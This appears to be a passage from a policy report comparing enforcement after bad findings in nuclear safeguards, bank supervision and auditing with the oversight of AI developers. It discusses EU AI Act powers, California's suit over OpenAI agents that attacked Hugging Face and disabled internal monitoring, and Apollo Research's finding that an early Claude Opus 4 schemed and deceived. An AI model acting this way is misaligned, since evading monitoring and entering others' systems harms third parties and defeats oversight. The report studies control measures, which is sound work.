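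Publicly funded evaluators wouldn't have to please clients or donors, but they would be exposed to political pressure. The PCAOB lost most of its board and part of its budget after a change of government, and American officials distrusted the leading AI evaluators until recently. A compulsory levy that the legislature doesn't have to renew each year would reduce this risk.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only because the law requires it, and that assessors may then find it harder to get the cooperation they need for deeper changes. This supports protecting employees who talk to evaluators, since an assigned evaluator will depend on them even more than an invited one. But it is a weak reason to let companies choose their own evaluators, because an invited evaluator may get more cooperation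 just by being easy to work with.

Anthropic and OpenAI could reduce the problem before any of these bodies exists by giving each evaluator a fixed two-year term that the company cannot end early without cause. They could also promise to publish the reason whenever an evaluator leaves, alongside the evaluator's own account. Listed companies already do something similar when they change auditors.

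## What happens after a bad finding

Even an evaluator with no ties to the company can write an honest report that changes nothing. Safeguards inspectors, bank examiners and financial auditors cannot punish anyone themselves, but each can pass a bad finding to a body with legal powers. An AI evaluator can usually only tell the company's managers and board, and then publish what the contract allows. The older regimes have stronger formal enforcement, but the bodies responsible for it have often used their powers late or not at all.

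### From the inspectors to the Security Council

When IAEA inspectors find a discrepancy, the agency first asks the state to explain it. If the explanation is inadequate, the director general reports to the Board of Governors, which can tell the state to correct the problem. If the agency still cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the board can report the state to the UN Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

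North Korea tested this procedure in 1993. It had told the agency that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. But the agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. In February 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April. In May, the Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

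The inspectors had caught North Korea lying about a few grams of material, but nobody made it open the two sites. In 1994, the United States negotiated a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production. The freeze lasted eight years, which was a real gain, but North Korea received fuel oil and a promise of new reactors in exchange. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. The UN Security Council imposed broad sanctions that month, more than 13 years after North Korea had refused to open the sites.

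In Iran, force came quickly from individual states rather than the Security Council, and it ended most inspections. The Iranian news site Tabnak has published what it presents as the IAEA's November 2026 report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). According to its chronology, the board found on 12 June 2025 that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. The two sides agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled that agreement in November, on the day the board passed another resolution against Iran.

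A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September, the board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By mid-November, inspectors still could not verify 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium or 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. Iran had enriched the first stock to 60%, so it contains

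60% × 440.9 kg ≈ 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of this kind of uranium within a month, but it had not seen Iran's stock for about 17 months. It says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing. This statement is closer to an auditor's disclaimer than to an adverse opinion, because the agency has not found that Iran moved the uranium to a weapons programme.

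A forceful response from the Council looks unlikely. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026) reports that Russia and China, which both have a veto, joined Iran in a statement making full inspections depend on an end to attacks and threats. Britain, France and Germany got around the veto in September 2025 by using a clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which old UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. Iran, Russia and China dispute that this was valid, but it shows that a penalty is easier to apply when a vote is needed to stop it rather than to impose it.

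Military action has followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a state that expects to be attacked after an unfavourable report has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Penalties out of proportion to a finding can therefore lead to inspectors losing the access they needed to make it.

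### Power to close a plant

National nuclear regulators can act on a bad finding without the agreement of other governments. In March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that control room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. It ordered the plant to shut down about a week later, and the reactors stayed shut for around two years.

The same agency hesitated to shut down the Davis-Besse plant. In the autumn of 2001, months before workers found the hole in the reactor lid, NRC staff suspected that tubes passing through such lids were cracking. They drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of December. The operator objected, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made that decision in large part to spare the operator expense.

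Sleeping operators are an obvious breach, but the cracks were only probable until someone looked. Most of the worrying findings about AI will be like the cracks. Even a regulator with full power to stop a training run would have to decide whether to cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars over a danger that might not exist.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Bank examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's problems years before it failed. *Bank Supervision* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, notes that the Federal Reserve had identified numerous concerns at the bank since 2018 but had never taken enforcement action. Meanwhile, the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion to more than $200 billion. The Federal Reserve did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022, according to its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley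 Bank* (2023). *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures* reports that staff started work on an enforcement action that month and had not finished when the bank failed in March 2023.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors acted faster than its supervisors, asking for $42 billion on 9 March 2023 and another $100 billion the next day. In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) acknowledged that the bank still had 31 unaddressed warnings from its supervisors, three times the average for similar banks, and partly blamed a shift towards less assertive supervision.

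According to GAO, examiners who found weak management could not simply point to a violation, because the Federal Reserve had no enforceable rule on how banks should govern themselves and manage risk. American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital looked healthy because its bond losses stayed off the balance sheet. GAO has suggested that Congress consider requiring regulators to act on other warning signs too, such as poor management or exposure to rising interest rates.

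The watchdog's report also gives some support to those who think examiners worry too much about process. It found that the team supervising the bank had concentrated on risk management procedures and had not looked closely enough at how rising interest rates were affecting the bonds. But even if the examiners had written one excellent finding about the bonds instead of 31 mixed ones, someone would still have had to make the bank act on it.

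GAO's idea of a trigger would suit AI quite well. For example, a rule could require that a company's agents lose internet access if its monitoring of them fails for more than a day, until the monitoring works again. Inspectors could check whether the monitoring was on without having to prove that the agents are dangerous, and the restriction wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to impose it.

### Whether examination makes banks safer

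One failed bank cannot show whether supervision works in general. Riskier banks attract more examiners, so simply comparing banks that have more examiners with banks that have fewer would make examiners look harmful. Two teams of economists found ways to avoid this bias.

The first study used a disruptive office move that reduced supervision while the rules stayed the same. In September 1983, the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations (banks that mainly made home loans) in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than relocate, and only two field supervisors remained for almost 500 institutions. Scrutiny took about two years to return to normal.

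Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treat this as a natural experiment. Their basic calculation is

effect = (change in the Dallas district) − (change in other districts).

According to an earlier draft, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018), institutions in the Dallas district raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 3.5 percentage points on average relative to institutions elsewhere, and by more than 7 points by the end of 1985. They also grew 15% to 21% faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look stronger. The draft roughly estimates that the gap in supervision caused 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion.

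The draft gives fairly convincing evidence that the oil and property boom in Texas does not explain the change. Ordinary commercial banks in the same district, which answered to other supervisors, showed no such change. The effect also appears in a comparison of only Arkansas and neighbouring Missouri, which both had little oil.

The end of the episode is the most relevant part for AI. In early 1986, other districts lent 250 staff for an intensive six-week effort, and the rise in risky investment stopped. Besides inspecting, the visitors brought many enforcement actions, sought to replace managers and sent prosecutors more than 500 criminal referrals. The study is therefore good evidence for supervision backed by legal powers, but it provides little evidence about what visitors without such powers would achieve.

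Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, studied a less drastic difference in supervision. (The figures here are from the 2019 revision; a journal published the paper in 2020.) The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks among the largest in its district can therefore get more attention than a similar bank that ranks much lower in another district. Hirtle and colleagues matched and compared such pairs.

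The banks that got more attention from supervisors had steadier earnings, and bad loans made up a 15% to 25% smaller share of their lending. A 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with an estimated 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings. The closely watched banks did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn less, which is evidence against the idea that inspection must hold companies back.

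Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the supervisors' actions mattered, or rule out every hidden difference between the matched banks. Both teams also worked for the Federal Reserve, which benefits from findings that supervision works. Even so, the two teams used quite different methods and reached the same broad conclusion, and I know of no comparable evidence for voluntary inspection without sanctions.

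### What an auditor does with an illegal act

Auditors who dispute a figure can withhold a clean opinion. Illegal acts have a stricter procedure, set out in section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act:

1. The auditor tells managers about the suspected act and makes sure that the audit committee knows.
2. If the act matters to the accounts, managers fail to deal with it, and the auditor expects to resign or withhold a clean opinion as a result, the auditor reports to the full board.
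3. The board has one business day to inform the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning does not remove this duty.

The law also protects the auditor from private lawsuits over the report's contents. Auditors rarely reach step 4, perhaps because boards give in earlier or because auditors avoid conclusions that would trigger the deadline.

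An auditor's resignation can also be powerful. In October 2024, Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, which makes servers for AI, and wrote that it could no longer rely on what managers told it. The share price fell by about a third in a day. A committee appointed by the board found no misconduct, and the company hired another auditor and filed its overdue accounts the following February, just in time to stay listed on Nasdaq.

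Investors reacted so strongly partly because the company had to disclose the resignation and could not keep its listing without audited accounts. If METR resigned from Anthropic, Anthropic could keep selling its models the next day. Legislators could copy steps 3 and 4 for AI without first creating a new agency. An evaluator who found a serious danger would tell the developer's board, which would have one business day to inform a named official. If the board did not, the evaluator would have to inform the official, and no confidentiality agreement could block the report.

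### Europe's powers over models

The European Commission has the broadest legal powers over frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the office can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

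The process starts with a formal request for information. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. One set asked developers about safety, security and independent outside evaluations, and the other asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data (Mondaq, *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, 2026). If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model itself. After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

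No fine or recall appears to have followed by early December. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and campaigners had urged the Commission to use its powers early, arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties. The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. When it announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, Trump warned that Europe would pay "a very big price".

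A recall would remove a model from the European market, which would seriously threaten the company's income. It would not stop the company from training the model or using it internally in San Francisco, and the attack on Hugging Face came from an internal test.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over that attack. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit claims that OpenAI violated the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about safety and letting its agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category for conduct that harms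 a whole community.

The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports. If the court counted one violation for each of the 80 alleged incidents, each of the two named defendants would owe

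80 × $2,500 = $200,000,

which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each misled customer, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

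Much of the state's evidence came from OpenAI itself. The company told Bonta's office about the 80 incidents, and the complaint also cites its public admission that internal agents had disabled monitoring. The state was right to use this information, but other developers may conclude that they should record less. Bank examiners avoid much of this problem because they can demand a bank's records. A law that required developers to report incidents would take away the advantage of not disclosing them.

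### When Washington can test but not block

Several American proposals, including OpenAI's blueprint for CAISI, would let the government test models but not block them. The best precedent is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes but cannot order anyone to act on its findings. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators have still adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

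That record depends on the FAA, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule and has to answer the board in writing. CAISI would be making recommendations without a comparable regulator to act on them. Separating investigators from enforcers is sound, since investigators can then speak plainly without having to defend past decisions, but the arrangement still needs an enforcer.

A Senate bill from Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and set penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). A single violation that lasted all year could cost up to about $91 million. That is less than 2% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion a year, so some companies might treat it as a cost of doing business.

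### Outside findings that changed a model

Pauses that developers chose after their own tests or incidents do not show that outside evaluators have any influence. The clearest case of an outside finding changing a model's availability is the US government's export control order against Anthropic's Fable 5, which followed another company's discovery. But that order had legal force and came only after the model's release.

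In an earlier case, which involved no government, Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic released a later version after further training. But according to the system card, Anthropic's own staff had seen similar problems, so Apollo Research may have confirmed a decision that Anthropic would have made anyway.

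Evaluators' findings have more often led developers to change the safeguards around a model. In 2025, CAISI reported two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. OpenAI also says it repaired some of the weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found in its internal monitoring. Companies seem willing to act on outside findings when the repair takes little work and doesn't delay the release. There is much less evidence of what they do when a repair would take a lot of work.

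### Publicity, investors and insurers

People who doubt that governments will act often hope that publicity will be enough, and some evidence supports them. From 2009, the American workplace safety agency issued press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a certain amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below that amount and found that a single press release improved safety at neighbouring workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 additional inspections would have.

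The press releases had a large effect for a page of text, but each one announced a legal penalty. Nearby employers learned that inspectors were active and imposed fines. Other AI developers get no such warning from an evaluator's report. Readers also need to understand how bad the finding is, which is hard when it is a redacted report on misaligned behaviour rather than a missing guard rail.

Investors may not punish a developer for a bad finding. They care about harm that lowers the value of their shares, and a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking could raise that value. Customers can leave, but the people most at risk from a rogue agent may not be customers of the company that trained it.

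Insurers have a better record. In the nineteenth century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and refused to cover unsafe ones. An AI insurer could require monitoring and charge more after a poor assessment. This should work reasonably well for frequent, moderate losses, such as when an agent deletes a customer's files.

It works badly for catastrophes. Suppose that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and that its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only

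1/1,000 × $100 billion = $100 million.

Even a perfectly rational company would want to insure against only a tenth of the danger. Private insurers were also unwilling to cover the full risk of the first commercial reactors, so Congress had to intervene with the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Publicity and insurance can add to a regulator's work and are better than nothing for now, but they are weakest against the harms that worry people most.

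### How fast the response has to be

Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a remedy that takes a year may apply to a model that nobody uses any more. The cases differ enormously in speed:

| Problem on record | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea refuses a special inspection, February 1993 | Broad UN sanctions, October 2006 | More than 13 years |
| The IAEA's board finds Iran in breach, June 2025 | Referral to the Security Council, September 2026 | 15 months |
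| The Federal Reserve starts work on enforcement against Silicon Valley Bank, August 2022 | None before the bank failed in March 2023 | 7 months without an order |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July 2026 | California files suit, November 2026 | 4 months, with no ruling yet |
| The NRC learns of sleeping operators, March 1987 | Order to shut down Peach Bottom | About a week |
| An auditor reports an illegal act to the board | Notice to the SEC | One or two business days |

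The fast responses were set out in advance, and one body could start each of them without waiting for a court or a vote. Bank regulators have a similar emergency power under 12 U.S.C. 1818(c). They can issue a temporary order that binds a bank as soon as the bank receives it, and the bank then has ten days to ask a court to set it aside.

An AI regulator could have the same power over a training run, an internal deployment or a release. A mistaken order would delay the developer by days or weeks, and a judge could limit the damage. Without such a power, an evaluator who discovered that a company's agents were evading monitoring would have to rely on the company to stop them voluntarily.
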